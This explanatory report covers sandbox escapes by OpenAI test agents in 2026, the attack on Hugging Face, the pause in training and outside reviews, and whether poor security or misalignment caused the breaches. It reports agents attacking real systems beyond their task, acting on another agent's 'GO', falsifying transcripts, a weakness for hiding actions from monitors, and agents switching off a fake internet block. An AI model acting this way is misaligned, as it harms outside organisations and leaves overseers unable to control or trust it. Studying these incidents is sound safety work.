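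Other measures change how OpenAI trains its models. It had sometimes rewarded agents for using unauthorised means to get around broken tasks. It now plans to reward them for recognising that a task is broken, asking for clarification or stopping. It is also training them to distrust instructions from unknown agents. In July, one agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because it had no authority to do so, but went ahead when another agent posted "GO".

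On 28 September, OpenAI called on developers to prepare safety cases before frontier training. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Requiring one before training is better than checking a model only before release, because the agents in this case learned to leave notes for each other during training.

A safety case can be accurate and still omit the danger. Before July, OpenAI could have truthfully stated, with evidence, that its test sandboxes had no direct internet access. To find the danger, a reviewer would have had to check which services each sandbox could reach, and what those services could reach in turn. The review also needs some independence from the developer, since a developer that overlooked a path when building the container may overlook it again when writing the case.

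### The pause and outside scrutiny by December

OpenAI resumed training its most advanced models on 1 October, this time without internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). By December, there was no public sign that training had stopped again.

The problem appears to have been wider than OpenAI first disclosed. By late October, the company had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reported that volunteers kept finding new sites where agents had gathered. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, traced agent activity back to at least 6 March, two months before the first note in OpenAI's account, though they could link only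 some of what they found to OpenAI. The Australian government learned that agents had accessed non-public files on a health statistics site only because OpenAI told it, 84 days late.

Zvi's *What Also Happened* calls OpenAI's conduct before the Hugging Face breach highly negligent and its disclosures slow, but describes its internal conduct since then as much more responsible. This assessment seems fair on the public evidence, although outsiders can check only a little of what happens inside the company.

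METR and Redwood Research carried out one such check, a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems. On 22 October they reported several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

METR wants outside investigations to go much further and establish whether particular training runs caused the misbehaviour and whether the developer's remedies would address it, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The investigation of the July attack did not cover OpenAI's earlier training incidents or its planned remedies. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* called its terms extremely restrictive and asked for the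 kind of access that American air accident investigators have. The comparison is apt because airlines cannot choose what to remove from a crash report.

Governments have also become involved. *Profitable Panic*, a sceptical essay about the public reaction, lists a US Federal Trade Commission investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic, a subpoena to OpenAI from California's attorney general, and a bipartisan Senate bill on AI agents. The safety accord that six companies signed at the White House in September is voluntary. None of these measures yet gives an outside inspector the right to examine a container before a developer uses it.

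### Ordinary security failure or misalignment

Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) reports that many critics blame the breaches on poor security at the companies. On this view, the remedy is better engineering. There is a lot of evidence of poor security. OpenAI gave thousands of agents the same login to a service that was not designed to keep them apart. It kept a test running after an alert, restarted its tests without removing the exit, and did not use its best monitors on them. The agents' task was to hack, so it should not have been very surprising that they hacked whatever they could reach.

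The agents' behaviour was also a cause. Many recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and did it anyway. One reasoned that this was "arguably unauthorized" and then went back to its goal. A few refused, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical". Those that refused had the same access as the others, so the weak barriers alone can't explain who took part. Agents also researched ways to falsify their own transcripts, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated contained small falsifications.

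OpenAI's later experiments support this reading. Agents attacked the surrounding systems over 100 times less often when they ran with the instructions and software used in its public products. Changing instructions cannot repair a sandbox, so most of the reduction must have come from a change in the agents' behavior. Supporters of the security explanation could reply that OpenAI had given unclear instructions in July. AISI likewise had not told its agents to leave real people alone.

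Better instructions do not always help, however. Anthropic reviewed the AISI incident and found it "very difficult" to get Mythos 5 to abandon its attack once it had begun, even after telling it that it was dealing with real developers. The AISI case is also hard to describe as a containment failure, because the institute had opened the connection itself, and the agent's conduct would have been unacceptable even in a perfect sandbox.

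The two explanations are compatible. Better barriers could have stopped the July attack whatever the agents were trying to do, and better-behaved agents would not have attacked even with weak barriers. The explanations differ most on how to prevent the next breach. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think stronger security alone will not be enough as agents become more capable. Their view is plausible for any container with a connection to the outside.

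After the October incidents, Trajectory Labs put agents in environments with no network and added a fake control that appeared to block the internet. The agents switched it off in all three runs that finished. They were still trying to get out, but they couldn't reach the internet because the container had no connection.
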